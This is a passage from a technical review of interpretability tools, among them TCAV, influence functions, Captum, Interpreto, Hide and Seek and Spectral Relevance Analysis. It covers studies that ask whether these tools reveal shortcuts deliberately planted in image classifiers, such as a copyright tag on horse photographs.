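Heatmaps show where a network is sensitive but not what it responds to there. A bright patch on a horse's flank could mean its colour, texture or outline. TCAV, short for Testing with Concept Activation Vectors, lets the user ask about a named concept. Been Kim and colleagues introduced it in 2018. For the copyright tag, it would work as follows:

1. Collect pictures that show the concept, here photographs with tags, and a comparison set without it.
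2. Run both sets through the network and record the activations, which are the outputs of the units, at one chosen layer.
3. Fit a linear classifier that separates the two sets of activations. The direction v that points from the comparison side to the concept side is the concept activation vector.
4. For each photograph of a horse, compute the gradient of the "horse" score with respect to that layer's activations, and take its dot product with v. A positive result means that a small step towards "tag" would raise the score.
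5. Report the share of horse photographs with a positive result.

Suppose a layer has two units, v = (0.6, 0.8), and the gradient for one photograph is (2, −1). The dot product is 0.6 × 2 − 0.8 × 1 = 0.4, so this photograph counts as positive. If 90 of 100 horse photographs count as positive, the TCAV score is 0.9.

The score measures how often the concept raises the class score, not by how much, so a dot product of 0.0004 counts the same as one of 0.4. Two random sets of pictures also produce a direction and a score, so the user should repeat the procedure with random sets and check whether the real concept's score clearly differs from theirs.

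The choice of examples matters most, because v may represent grass if all the tagged photographs show fields and the untagged ones show stables. Ready-made collections can be wrong too. In *Hide and Seek*, Tokas, Nair and colleagues (2026) checked a public collection of 170 concepts and found that 27 had unreliable labels, including "eye", "clock" and "faucet".

### Tracing a prediction to training examples

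Influence functions estimate how a prediction would change if a particular example had not been in the training data. Retraining without it would answer this directly, but a developer with 50,000 examples would have to retrain 50,000 times. Statisticians devised a shortcut. If L is the loss (the penalty for a wrong output), removing training example z changes the loss on a test example by about

(1/n) × ∇L(z_test)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z)

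where n is the number of training examples, each ∇L is a gradient with respect to the model's parameters, and H is the matrix of second derivatives of the average training loss. A positive result means that removing z would make the test prediction worse, so z was helping.

Suppose a model has one parameter, θ, and predicts θ for everything, with a loss of ½(y − θ)². Training on 100 numbers with an average of 3 gives θ = 3, and H is 1. The gradient is 3 − 2 = 1 for a test value of 2, and 3 − 13 = −10 for a training value of 13. The formula gives an estimated change in test loss of 1 × (−10)/100 = −0.1, so removing the 13 should improve the prediction. Retraining without it lowers θ to 2.90 and changes the test loss by −0.096, close to the estimate.

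For a neural network, H makes the calculation demanding because it has a row and a column for every parameter. With a million parameters, it has 10¹² entries and takes up four terabytes at four bytes each, and inverting it directly takes on the order of 10¹⁸ operations. Practical versions approximate the product with H⁻¹ without building H, but they still need a gradient for each training example they rank. The derivation also assumes that training ended at the bottom of a bowl-shaped loss. Neural networks generally don't meet this condition, so the estimates can be poor.

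Captum includes TracIn, which estimates how much each training example influenced a prediction without computing the Hessian. It uses copies of the network saved during training. At each copy, it takes the dot product of the training example's gradient and the test example's gradient, then adds up the results, weighted by the size of the training steps. For a horse photograph, the highest-ranked training examples might all be tagged pictures, but the developer would still have to notice what they have in common.

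### What Captum packages and what it leaves to the user

Captum's *Algorithm Descriptions* sorts attribution methods into three groups: those that credit the input features for the output, those that credit the units in a hidden layer for the output, and those that credit the input features for the activity of one hidden unit. Captum also includes LIME, KernelSHAP and other methods that only need to run the model. All the methods follow the same pattern of commands, so a user can switch between them by changing a line or two. This makes them easy to compare, but also easy to run without knowing their weaknesses. Guided backpropagation, for example, is still on the list, and its description doesn't mention the sanity checks.

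The user has to make several choices for each method:

| Method | Choices |
|---|---|
| Gradient map | Target class |
| SmoothGrad | Target class, noise level, number of copies |
| Integrated Gradients | Target class, baseline, number of steps |
| Grad-CAM | Target class, layer |
| TCAV | Target class, layer, concept examples, comparison examples |
| TracIn | Predictions to explain, training data, saved copies of the network |

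The target class matters because the map shows which parts of the photograph influenced the score for that class, so maps for "horse" and "dog" can differ. Choosing a layer requires some knowledge of the network's design. Grad-CAM users often choose the last convolutional layer, which is the last layer whose spatial layout still matches the image.

Captum can check some of the results. For Integrated Gradients, it reports how far the attributions are from adding up to the change in output, so the user knows when to add integration steps. Captum's *Model Interpretability for PyTorch* gives an example where the error is below one millionth. Even when the sum is accurate, the baseline may be a poor choice.

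Two metrics apply more widely. Infidelity measures how well an attribution predicts the effect of changing the input:

infidelity = E[(Iᵀφ − (F(x) − F(x − I)))²]

where φ is the attribution, I is a random change to the input and E is the average over such changes. For F = x₁ × x₂ at (2, 3), the gradient is (3, 2). If both inputs fall by 1, it predicts a drop of 5, but the output drops from 6 to 2, which is 4, so the squared error is 1. If only x₁ falls by 1, the prediction is exactly right. The score therefore depends on which changes the user considers.

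The other metric, maximum sensitivity, is the largest relative change in the attribution when the input changes slightly. Lower is better, since nearly identical images should have similar explanations. But a heatmap that was the same for every photograph would get a perfect zero, so a low score alone doesn't show that an explanation is good.

Kokhlikyan and colleagues also measured running times on VGG19, a large image network. Integrated Gradients with 2,990 steps took 41.6 seconds for one image on one graphics processor and 15.1 seconds on eight. At that rate, 300 steps on one processor would take about four seconds. Feature ablation, which hides parts of the input and records the change in output, took 140.4 seconds on one processor and 22.0 seconds on eight, even though each batch tested several features at once.

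### Interpreto and concepts nobody named in advance

Language models split text into words and word fragments, so explanations for them highlight words instead of pixels. *Interpreto* (Poché, Mullor and colleagues, 2025) presents a Python library for language models in the format used by Hugging Face, the model-sharing platform. The library offers four attribution methods that alter the text and six that use gradients, including Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad. In one example, an emotion classifier labels a sentence "joy" mainly because of the word "thrilled".

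The library's more unusual part finds concepts automatically. With TCAV, the user has to suspect the copyright tag before testing for it. Interpreto instead searches the network's activations for recurring patterns, in four steps:

1. Split the network at a chosen layer and record the activations there for a set of texts.
2. Break the activations down into a limited number of patterns. If A is a table with one row of activations per text, the software looks for smaller tables C and D such that A ≈ C × D. Each row of D is a pattern, and C records how strongly each pattern is present in each text.
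3. Give each pattern a name. The user can read the words or texts that activate it most, or have another language model suggest a label.
4. Use gradients to estimate how much each pattern contributes to the predictions.

Step 2 can also use a sparse autoencoder, a small network that learns to rebuild the activations from a few active patterns at a time.

Attributions take seconds, since they need 10 to 100 runs of the model or 5 to 20 gradient calculations. In an example with 100 news articles and 20 patterns, steps 1 to 3 took under three minutes on a consumer graphics card. Large sparse autoencoders can take hours.

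The concept labels are the weakest part. The first ten in the news example include "Proper Noun Indicators", "Entity Names", "Named Entity Indicators" and "Entity References", which are hard to tell apart. Poché and colleagues acknowledge that labels depend heavily on the instructions given to the labelling model. They add that a meaningless concept could come from a bad model, a bad set of patterns or a bad label, and that nobody can determine which.

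They illustrate the library with a developer whose emotion classifier makes mistakes. KernelSHAP highlights words that look plausible but don't help. The concepts suggest that the model fails to separate fear from sadness, and the developer then finds that the data sources used different numbers for the same emotions. This is a scenario, not a user study, but the bug is realistic.

Interpreto can't yet test a concept that the user names in advance, though its developers plan to add this.

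### Hiding a concept from a black box

TCAV and Interpreto's concept search both need the network's internals. Tokas and colleagues' method, Hide and Seek, tests named concepts on image models without them. To find out whether a classifier uses smiles to predict "male", it goes through these steps:

1. A separate model that relates text to images searches a collection for the 50 pictures that best match "smiling".
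2. The same model divides each picture into patches and scores how well each patch matches. The software selects patches more than 1.5 standard deviations above the average, typically about 7% of them.
3. The software hides those patches. It tries up to seven ways of doing so, such as blurring them or filling them with black, and keeps the one that removes the concept most cleanly.
4. The classifier runs on both versions, and the concept's score for that picture is M(x) − M(x̃), the probability of "male" before hiding minus the probability after.

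If hiding the mouth lowers the probability from 0.90 to 0.60, smiling gets a score of 0.30 for that picture. For an overall score, the method averages these scores over the pictures and divides by their standard deviation. This can rank a small, consistent effect above a larger, more variable one. A concept with an average effect of about 0.02 and a standard deviation of 0.01 gets 2, while one with an average effect of 0.20 and a standard deviation of 0.20 gets 1. A developer looking for the largest effects should therefore also check the averages.

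Tokas and colleagues compared Hide and Seek's scores with reference values on two sets of photographs. For one classifier of celebrity faces, the rank correlation was 0.62, compared with 0.32 for TCAV. On everyday scenes, the correlations were 0.32 and 0.03. The comparison favours Hide and Seek because the reference values also came from hiding concepts, though with more accurate outlines. To address this, the researchers trained classifiers with a planted shortcut, a coloured block in a fixed position. As the classifiers relied more on the block, Hide and Seek's scores for real concepts fell, as they should. This is encouraging, but it doesn't show that the method would have helped anyone discover the block.

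Methods that don't need a model's internals can also test models that TCAV can't. Tokas and colleagues hid objects in photographs and recorded how ten captioning models, including OpenAI's GPT-4o, changed their use of words such as "he" and "she". A tie made male words more likely in nine of the ten models, and a cake made female words more likely in seven.

The method only works for concepts that occupy a specific part of the image, so it can't test for lighting or a sepia tone. It also relies on the separate model to find the right patches, and that model has its own biases. For example, it can give "baldness" and "male" similar representations, so the method includes a step to separate overlapping concepts. A face with a blurred mouth, like an image with blanked-out tissue, may also be unlike anything in the training data.

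### What these methods demand

| Demand | Captum | Interpreto | Hide and Seek |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access to the model | Internals for most methods; training data and saved copies for TracIn | A language model's internals | The ability to run the model and read its probabilities |
| Programming | Python and PyTorch | A short Python script | Python |
| Computing time | Seconds for gradient methods; far more for influence over a large training set | Seconds for attributions; minutes to hours for concepts | Four to six minutes for the face photographs, then 6 to 11 seconds for each further model |
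| Statistical knowledge | Enough to choose a baseline and know what each number measures | Enough to compare methods that may disagree | Enough to interpret scores that mix size and consistency |
| Knowledge of the subject area | Whether the highlighted region should matter, and which concepts to test | Whether a discovered pattern is meaningful and acceptable | Which concepts to hide |

Captum used to include Captum Insights, an interactive display in which users could pick examples, classes and methods with the mouse. Captum's developers retired the display after version 0.8.0, so users of the current version, 0.9.0, have to write code for each comparison. Interpreto's website needs no code, but it only shows explanations that its developers computed beforehand for six models. A developer can use it to learn what the methods produce, but not to examine a new classifier.

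## Experiments with planted shortcuts: do explanations reveal a hidden flaw?

A developer who computes a heatmap with Captum usually can't check it, because nobody knows what the network relies on. To get around this, researchers can plant a flaw by altering the training data so that a shortcut predicts the label. They train a network on this data and test whether it relies on the shortcut, because D'Amour and colleagues found that networks trained on the same data can use different criteria. They then look at whether explanations show the shortcut and whether people notice it.

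### Birds on sky and dogs on bamboo

In *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020) planted a shortcut in a network that tells birds from dogs. They placed every bird on a background of sky and every dog in a bamboo forest. After training, the network was 97% accurate on pictures of sky and bamboo with no animals in them, so it had learned to use the background.

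They then made heatmaps with 15 methods, including LIME, KernelSHAP, SmoothGrad and Integrated Gradients, and compared each with two reference maps. One reference assigns all importance to the background and none to the animal. The other weights the background by the heatmap for the same scene without an animal. They measured similarity with the structural similarity index, which is 1 for identical images and close to 0 for unrelated ones.

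Thirteen of the 15 methods scored between 0.44 and 0.70 against the first reference, and the other two, both variants of SmoothGrad, scored below 0.08. All 15 scored between 0.78 and 0.98 against the second reference, but this is a lenient standard because the reference is partly made from a heatmap. Most of the heatmaps showed that the network was using the background.

Heatmaps were much less useful for detecting other flaws. In one test, the researchers gave 10% of the training images the wrong label. They compared the heatmap for a mislabelled image with the heatmap for the same image from a network trained on the correct label. The similarity was between 0.73 and 0.99, depending on the method. A developer who sees a dog outlined in a heatmap can't tell from it that the image was labelled as a bird in the training data.

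The group repeated its 2018 sanity check with random weights. Guided backpropagation failed again, and several related methods also failed. The group also ran pictures of clothes through networks trained on other kinds of image. Some of the heatmaps looked much like those from a network trained on clothes, although for most methods their pixel rankings were almost unrelated. Judging heatmaps by eye can therefore be misleading.

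### How people judged the flawed networks

In the same study, 54 people recruited through a university mailing list played the role of quality testers for a company that sells animal classifiers. More than 80% reported experience with machine learning. Participants saw photographs of dogs with a network's predictions and heatmaps, and rated whether the network was ready to sell, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). In the shortcut version, each breed had its own background, such as a canyon for beagles and a highway for pugs.

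| Median rating | Gradient map | SmoothGrad | Integrated Gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound network | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| Network that relies on the background | 2 | 2 | 3 |

With gradient maps and SmoothGrad, people rated the flawed network two points lower. Most participants said its heatmaps did not highlight the part of the image they expected. But the ratings varied widely, and some people still recommended the network. Integrated Gradients didn't help, with average ratings of about 2.8 for the sound network and 3.1 for the flawed one.

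Participants were much more decisive about the other flaws. They firmly rejected a network trained on random labels, one whose last layer had random weights, and one that had to classify breeds absent from its training data. But their main reason was that the predictions were wrong, which they could see without a heatmap. In the shortcut test, the photographs had the same backgrounds as the training images, so the predictions were probably mostly right and did not reveal the flaw.

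Adebayo and colleagues point out that this may depend on the task, since many people can recognise a wrongly labelled pug but few can recognise a wrongly graded X-ray. The study also had no group that saw only photographs and predictions, so some of the doubts about the flawed network may have come from seeing every pug on a highway.

### Known and unknown shortcuts

The researchers in the bird and dog experiment knew where to look, but a developer usually doesn't. In *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) imagine an engineer who receives a network that detects arthritis in knee X-rays and doesn't know that it relies on a hospital's tag. They cite a real case in which a network for detecting hip fractures relied on the type of scanner.

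The researchers trained classifiers to sort hand X-rays into five stages of development, knee X-rays into five grades of arthritis, and photographs of dogs into ten breeds. In each experiment, they added one of three signals to the training images of a single class: a hospital tag, a pattern of stripes, or a blurred background. For the hand X-rays, that class was "pre-puberty".

To confirm that a network relied on a signal, they calculated a spurious score:

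score = P(output is class j after adding the signal | output was another class before)

where j is the class that had the signal in training. Suppose a network puts 200 untagged X-rays in classes other than "pre-puberty". If adding the tag changes 180 of them to "pre-puberty", the score is 0.90. The researchers called a network "spurious" if its score was above 0.85 and "normal" if it was below 0.1 for every signal and class.

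They then defined three measures of how well an explanation method works:

- The known-signal measure compares the flawed network's heatmap for a tagged image with an ideal map that highlights only the tag. A high value is good.
- The cause-for-concern measure compares the flawed and sound networks' heatmaps for *untagged* images. A high value is bad, because it means that a developer who has only untagged images would see nothing unusual.
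- The false-alarm measure compares the two networks' heatmaps for tagged images. A high value is bad, because the sound network's map then looks like evidence of a shortcut it doesn't use.

The results below are for hand X-rays and again use the structural similarity index. The researchers treat 0.2 to 0.4 as weak similarity, 0.5 to 0.7 as moderate and above 0.75 as high.

| Method | Known signal: tag | Known signal: blur | Cause for concern: tag | Cause for concern: blur | False alarm: tag | False alarm: blur |
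|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient map | 0.65 | 0.21 | 0.37 | 0.28 | 0.51 | 0.48 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.66 | 0.20 | 0.39 | 0.29 | 0.55 | 0.49 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.67 | 0.19 | 0.35 | 0.24 | 0.53 | 0.47 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.81 | 0.13 | 0.75 | 0.64 | 0.68 | 0.51 |

When the image contained the tag, the heatmaps showed it fairly well. None of the methods showed the blur, even though the researchers knew it was there.

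Adebayo and colleagues conclude from the cause-for-concern measure that the methods fail when the shortcut is unknown. The results clearly support this for guided backpropagation. For the other three methods, the similarity is weak by the researchers' own scale, so the flawed network's heatmaps for untagged images did differ from the sound network's. The conclusion is probably still right in practice, because a developer normally has only one network and nothing to compare it with, and a heatmap of an untagged hand can't point to a tag. Even if the developer had a second network, a difference wouldn't prove a flaw, since two sound networks might also produce different heatmaps.

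### False alarms

The false alarms may be more worrying, because they can mislead even a developer who suspects the right shortcut. The researchers also compared heatmaps of tagged images from the network without the shortcut to an ideal map that highlights only the tag. On dog photographs, the four methods had similarity scores between 0.73 and 0.81. Gradient maps scored 0.76 for this network and 0.71 for the flawed one, so they looked slightly *more* like evidence of a shortcut when there was none.

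The index probably exaggerates how much the maps agree, because it also counts areas where both are dark. Even so, a bright tag on a heatmap isn't enough to show that the network relies on the tag. The developer still has to edit the image and rerun the network, which is how the researchers calculated the spurious score.

### Concepts and training examples

The 2022 study also tested two alternatives to heatmaps, including TCAV, which measures how often a named concept raises a class's score. For the hand X-rays, a radiologist marked the parts of the hand and wrist that doctors use to judge a child's bone age. When the researchers also gave TCAV the tag or the stripes as a concept, it showed that the flawed network relied on them, but it had difficulty detecting reliance on the blur. When they tested only the anatomical concepts, they couldn't distinguish the flawed network's scores from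 the sound one's. TCAV did produce fewer false alarms than heatmaps.

The other alternative ranked training examples by their influence on a prediction. For a tagged test image, more of the top-ranked training images had the tag when the network was flawed. But the developer has to choose a tagged test image first. A common quality check for such rankings is the share of top-ranked images in the same class as the test image. This share rose when the network relied on a shortcut, so the check made the flawed network look better.

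The researchers tried ACE, which is meant to find concepts automatically so that nobody has to name them. It cuts images into segments and treats groups of similar segments as concepts. The tag came out as a separate segment in only 25% of the examples they tested, and the method was ineffective for stripes and blur.

### Telling people what to look for

The researchers then asked 200 people to rate dog-breed classifiers on the same five-point scale. They warned only one of two groups about possible shortcuts. Participants saw SmoothGrad heatmaps, TCAV scores, influential training examples or only the predictions.

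| Median rating | Sound network, no warning | Flawed network, no warning | Sound network, warning | Flawed network, warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmoothGrad | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training examples | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Predictions only | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |

No method led people who had not been warned to reject the flawed network. SmoothGrad and TCAV made them more doubtful, but the median rating only fell from 4 to 3, the middle of the scale. With influential training examples, people gave both networks a 3, so they were more cautious but no better at telling the networks apart.

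Even with a warning, only people who saw TCAV scores rejected the flawed network. Those who saw just the predictions had no way to follow up the warning, and they rated the flawed network higher than the sound one.

### Why heatmaps succeeded in earlier studies

These results seem to contradict the husky and wolf experiment, in which most students identified the snow after seeing LIME explanations. Adebayo and colleagues argue that explanations have mostly succeeded with shortcuts that someone already knew about or suspected. A heatmap can reveal a tag only if the developer chooses an image that contains the tag and computes the heatmap for the class the tag predicts. The students didn't have to choose images because the researchers had picked the photographs.

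In an experiment in *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025), researchers trained a network to recognise sheep by a patch they had added to the training images. They then examined a test image without the patch, which the network got wrong. Grad-CAM mainly highlighted the sheep. The error was caused by the patch's absence, which a heatmap of that image can't show.

But people do sometimes find shortcuts they weren't expecting. Ribeiro and colleagues used LIME to find that a newsgroup classifier relied on the word "Posting", which nobody had planted. That shortcut was easier to find than a blurred background because it was common in the data and appeared in the explanation as a readable word.

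Heatmaps can also help people learn how a flawed network behaves. In *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*, Colin, Fel and colleagues (2021) repeated the husky and wolf task with 242 people. Over three rounds, participants saw 15 photographs with the network's predictions, and after each round they predicted its output for new photographs without heatmaps. By the last round, people who had trained with Grad-CAM heatmaps were right 84% of the time, compared with 63% for those who had seen no heatmaps. Another group saw heatmaps unrelated to the network and scored 61%, so having something extra to look at didn't account for the improvement.

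This is good evidence that heatmaps can reveal a shortcut in the background. But in another task, where a network often confused two species of fox, none of the six methods helped people predict its output. Colin and colleagues suggest that this is because heatmaps show which part of an image a network relies on but not what it detects there, which matters most when two classes look alike.

### Explanations against a sorted set of pictures

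A developer could also just look at which images get which scores. *Do Users Benefit From Interpretable Vision?* (Sixt, Schuessler and colleagues, 2022) tested this with computer-generated pictures of two invented animals made of blocks. The animals differ in leg position, but the researchers also made colour and block shape correlate with the species. To check what the trained network relied on, they changed one attribute at a time. Moving the legs changed 41.7% of predictions, changing the colour 7.1% and changing the block shape 3.9%.

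Each participant then judged whether five attributes mattered to the network. One group saw 50 pictures arranged by the network's score. Another saw counterfactuals, in which an animal gradually changed until the prediction flipped. The last group saw concepts that software had found in the network. The results cover 192 people, and guessing would give 50% accuracy.

| Correct answers | All five attributes | Colour (relevant) | Background (irrelevant) |
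|---|---|---|---|
| Pictures sorted by score | 80.8% | 59.2% | 95.8% |
| Counterfactuals | 84.5% | 82.3% | 79.0% |
| Automatically found concepts | 32.2% | 32.2% | 18.6% |

Counterfactuals were better for finding the colour shortcut but caused more false alarms about the background, because the background's colour also shifted slightly in the counterfactual pictures. Overall, they did not do significantly better than the sorted pictures, which need no explanation software.

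People often missed the colour shortcut because they expected it to hold in every picture. If they saw even a few blue animals of both species, they concluded that colour didn't matter. Real shortcuts usually have exceptions too, so developers could easily make the same mistake.

### Bright objects attract attribution

If sound networks also produce heatmaps that highlight a tag, something other than the network's criteria must be affecting the heatmaps. Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026), in *Feature salience*, tested whether it is how much the object stands out. They trained networks to tell cats from dogs, with a translucent watermark on some of the images, in three versions:

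- The watermark was on 80% of the dogs and 20% of the cats, so it was a shortcut.
- It was on half the dogs and half the cats, so it said nothing about the species.
- There were no watermarks in training.

The networks in the first version learned the shortcut. Their AUC was 0.92 on test images with the same imbalance and 0.79 when the watermark was equally common on cats and dogs.

The researchers then added the watermark to test images and computed heatmaps with five methods, including Integrated Gradients and two versions of layer-wise relevance propagation, which the next section explains. They divided the average attribution in the watermark's area by the average for the whole image. The ratio was typically about 2 with the watermark and 1 without it for all three kinds of network.

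Across all three kinds, whether the test image contained a watermark explained 45% to 67% of the variation in this ratio, depending on the method. When the researchers compared only the first two kinds, whether the watermark had been a shortcut in training explained at most 3%. A simple edge detector also highlighted the watermark.

They also trained networks on images stored with reversed brightness values, so that dark pixels had high numbers and bright pixels had low ones. The images held the same information, and the networks classified them about as well as before. But two of the methods now gave the watermarked area less attribution than the same area without a watermark. This is strong evidence that those methods depend heavily on the pixel values themselves, which makes sense for methods that multiply by the input, as Integrated Gradients does with a black baseline.

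Clark and colleagues conclude that heatmaps mostly reflect how much a feature stands out, and that researchers should re-examine earlier successes. One such success was the discovery of a copyright tag on horse photographs, which the next section covers. A heatmap could have highlighted that tag whether or not the network relied on it.

The conclusion is a little too strong in one respect. Networks trained without watermarks became less accurate when half the images had one, with AUC falling from 0.90 to 0.87. The watermark therefore affected their outputs, so a heatmap that highlighted it wasn't entirely wrong. A network trained on the balanced images may also use the watermark's pixels to recover what is underneath. In both cases the watermark matters to the network without being a shortcut, and the developer can't tell from the heatmap which case applies.

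The study also used only one type of network and the methods' default settings, and ignored whether attributions were positive or negative. It did not test SmoothGrad or Grad-CAM, which helped people in the husky and wolf task. Still, it shows that highlighting a conspicuous object is weak evidence of a shortcut, which is consistent with the false alarms in the 2022 study.

### How much planted flaws say about real ones

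Planted shortcuts are artificial, and this could bias the results in either direction. A network with a spurious score above 0.85 relies almost completely on its shortcut, whereas a real network may mix a shortcut with sound criteria, and that mix would be harder to detect. Sixt and colleagues add that pasted backgrounds look so odd that people easily suspect them. But real developers know their data better than the participants did and can spend weeks on a network instead of a single session.

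Real flaws can be hard to find. *Mask of Truth* hid different parts of medical images and measured how well networks still worked. The chest X-ray results gave strong evidence of shortcuts, but the accuracy figures for glaucoma, an eye disease, did not reveal any. *Mask of Truth* also warns that a network can use the wrong feature within the correct part of the eye, in which case the heatmap would look right.

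Another limitation is that only about half of the 200 people in the 2022 study had ever trained a model, and only 51 described themselves as machine learning researchers or practitioners. Specialists might do better, although the 2020 study's more experienced participants also had trouble with the shortcut.

The ratings may also undercount the people who noticed the shortcut. In pilot tests, Sixt and colleagues found that people called a model fit for deployment even when they knew it was biased. In Kaur and colleagues' survey, doubts about the model had similarly little effect on deployment ratings. Someone who gave a rating of 3 may therefore still have noticed the shortcut. Asking people which features the network uses, as Sixt and colleagues did, is a better test.

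### Letting software form the suspicion

If the main difficulty is knowing what to test, software could propose features to test. *Automated Detection of Visual Attribute Reliance with a Self-Reflective Agent* (Li, Lopez Camuñas and colleagues, 2025) does this with a language model that can generate and edit images and run the classifier on them. The model proposes a feature the classifier may rely on, tests that hypothesis, and then checks its conclusion on new images with and without the feature. If the scores don't fit the conclusion, it revises the hypothesis and starts again. Most runs took two to four rounds.

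The researchers tested the system on 130 classifiers with known flaws, such as a bird detector that gives lower scores when there is no beach in the image. Its descriptions predicted the classifiers' behaviour better than those of a similar system that didn't check its conclusions. In a harder test, five classifiers responded fully only when two features were present together, and the system found both features in four of them. When either feature was enough, it found both in only one case out of five, probably because it stopped after finding the first.

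These flaws were even more artificial than those in the other studies. The researchers combined an object detector with a second model that lowered the score when a feature was missing, instead of training the classifiers on biased data. The system also found dependencies in real models. CLIP, a widely used image model, recognised teachers partly by their classrooms, and an object detector for self-driving cars relied on crosswalks to detect pedestrians.

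This approach avoids false alarms caused by bright objects because it measures how the output changes instead of using a heatmap. But it can test for a flaw only if it generates that hypothesis and can produce images to test it. It did worse on unusual flaws, such as an apron detector that works better on men, and Li and colleagues suspect that the language model's learned associations were the reason.

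*Uncovering shortcut learning in audio classifiers by discovering recurring concepts in temporal explanations* (2026) applies a similar idea to sound. It describes software that looks for sounds that recur in a classifier's explanations and puts them into words. The researchers planted five shortcuts, and the classifiers learned four of them. The software clearly identified three and described the fourth, the sound of wind, only as a continuous sound. It raised no false alarms for classifiers that hadn't learned a shortcut.

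## Spectral Relevance Analysis: searching a whole dataset for shortcuts

Like the audio software, Spectral Relevance Analysis (SpRAy) looks for recurring patterns in a classifier's explanations, but it works on heatmaps of images. A single heatmap can reveal an unknown shortcut only if the developer happens to choose an image that contains it. SpRAy instead computes a heatmap for every image in a class, groups similar heatmaps and shows the groups to a person. The developer doesn't have to suspect a particular shortcut in advance, but still has to recognise one when looking at the groups.

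*Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2019) introduced Spectral Relevance Analysis. Clever Hans was a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was really watching its trainer's reactions, and researchers often use its name for models that rely on shortcuts.

### Layer-wise relevance propagation

The heatmaps come from layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP). It starts with the network's score for a class and passes it back through the layers until every pixel has a share, called its relevance. Each unit divides the relevance it has received among the units that feed it, in proportion to what they contributed:

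R_i = Σ_j (z_ij / Σ_k z_kj) × R_j

Here R_j is the relevance of unit j, and z_ij is the output of unit i multiplied by the weight of its connection to j. The sum over k covers all units that feed into j.

Take an invented network with two inputs, tag = 1 and animal = 2, and two hidden units:

- Unit A = 3 × tag + 0.5 × animal = 3 + 1 = 4
- Unit B = 1 × tag + 0.5 × animal = 1 + 1 = 2
- Score = 2 × A + 1 × B = 8 + 2 = 10

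Going backwards, the method gives A 8 of the 10 points and B the other 2. The tag supplied three quarters of A's value and half of B's, so its relevance is 6 + 1 = 7. The animal's relevance is 2 + 1 = 3, and the two relevances add up to the score of 10.

The rule becomes unstable when contributions nearly cancel. If a unit's inputs contribute 3 and −2.9, their total is 0.1, and the rule gives them 30 times and −29 times the unit's relevance. Practical versions therefore add a small constant to the denominator or treat positive and negative contributions separately. They often use different rules for different layers, and all of these choices affect the heatmap.

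### From heatmaps to clusters

SpRAy then works as follows:

1. Compute an LRP heatmap for every image of one class, such as every photograph of a horse.
2. Shrink each heatmap to a grid of 20 by 20 cells by adding up the relevance in each cell. Lapuschkin and colleagues got similar results with grids from 5 by 5 to 50 by 50.
3. Link each heatmap to the ones most similar to it, and use the links to divide the heatmaps into clusters.
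4. Have a person look at the images and heatmaps in the unusual clusters, especially small ones that lie apart from the rest.

The word "spectral" refers to the mathematics in the third step. Let W be a table of the link strengths between heatmaps, and D a table with each heatmap's total link strength on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere. The eigenvalues of L = D − W, a set of numbers that characterise the table, show how many groups there are. Suppose there are four heatmaps, linked only in the pairs 1 and 2, and 3 and 4, each with strength 1. The eigenvalues are 0, 0, 2 and 2, and the two zeros mean there are two groups. Adding a weak link of 0.1 between heatmaps 2 and 3 changes the eigenvalues to 0, 0.10, 2 and 2.10. Only one is now zero, but the jump after the second still points to two groups.

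A developer can also use the eigenvalues to choose which class to examine first, because low eigenvalues after the initial one suggest well-separated clusters. The developer can view the clusters with t-SNE, a method for plotting each heatmap as a dot, with similar heatmaps close together.

### The horses and the copyright tag

Lapuschkin and colleagues tested SpRAy on PASCAL VOC 2007, a widely used set of 9,963 photographs showing 20 kinds of object. They compared a neural network with an older type of model, a Fisher vector classifier, which summarises many small patches of an image and feeds the summary to a linear model. The two were about equally good at recognising horses. Their average precision, which measures how well a model ranks horse photographs above the others, was 81.6% for the network and 80.5% for the Fisher vector classifier.

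The network's heatmaps highlighted the horse and rider, but for some photographs the Fisher vector classifier's highlighted a copyright tag in the bottom left corner. About a fifth of the horse photographs had such a tag, and apparently nobody had noticed in the years researchers had been using the collection.

To check that the classifier relied on the tag, the researchers edited the images. When they removed the tag from a horse photograph, the classifier no longer recognised the horse. When they added the tag to a picture of a sports car in a meadow, the classifier's output changed to "horse". Removing the tag made almost no difference to the neural network's output.

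These edits also answer most of the objection that Clark and colleagues raised, that a heatmap might highlight a conspicuous tag whether or not the model uses it. In addition, the network's heatmaps for the same photographs did not form separate clusters around the tag, so its conspicuousness can't be the whole explanation. (The two models required different LRP rules, which makes this comparison less clean than the edits.)

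SpRAy ranked "horse" as the class with the most clearly separated clusters and divided its heatmaps into four groups: horses with riders, tags in upright photographs, tags in wide photographs, and the hurdles used in show jumping. The researchers had already found the tag by reading heatmaps one at a time, so this shows only that SpRAy can recover a known shortcut.

The same analysis did find a pattern in the neural network that the researchers had missed when they read heatmaps for all 20 classes by hand. The network accepted only square images, so the researchers had padded the photographs by copying the pixels at their edges. For aeroplanes, this often produced plain blue strips at the top and bottom. SpRAy found a small cluster of aeroplane photographs whose heatmaps highlighted those strips.

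They then tried other kinds of padding. Random noise lowered the "aeroplane" score the most, while sky-blue padding lowered it much less. On photographs of other objects, padding with a suitable plain colour raised the "aeroplane" score. Although the network did not depend mainly on the padding, the discovery is better evidence for SpRAy than the horse case because nobody had suspected the flaw.

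### Zennit, CoRelAy and ViRelAy

Anders, Neumann and colleagues (2021), in *Software for Dataset-wide XAI*, describe three free Python packages that cover the whole procedure:

- Zennit computes LRP heatmaps for PyTorch networks. It assigns a rule to each layer and, where necessary, temporarily rewrites the network into a form that the rules can handle, for example by merging neighbouring layers.
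- CoRelAy shrinks and clusters the heatmaps. It stores intermediate results, so changing one setting doesn't mean repeating every calculation.
- ViRelAy displays the results in a web browser. The user selects dots on the t-SNE map and sees the corresponding photographs, with or without the heatmaps on top, and can share the selection as a link.

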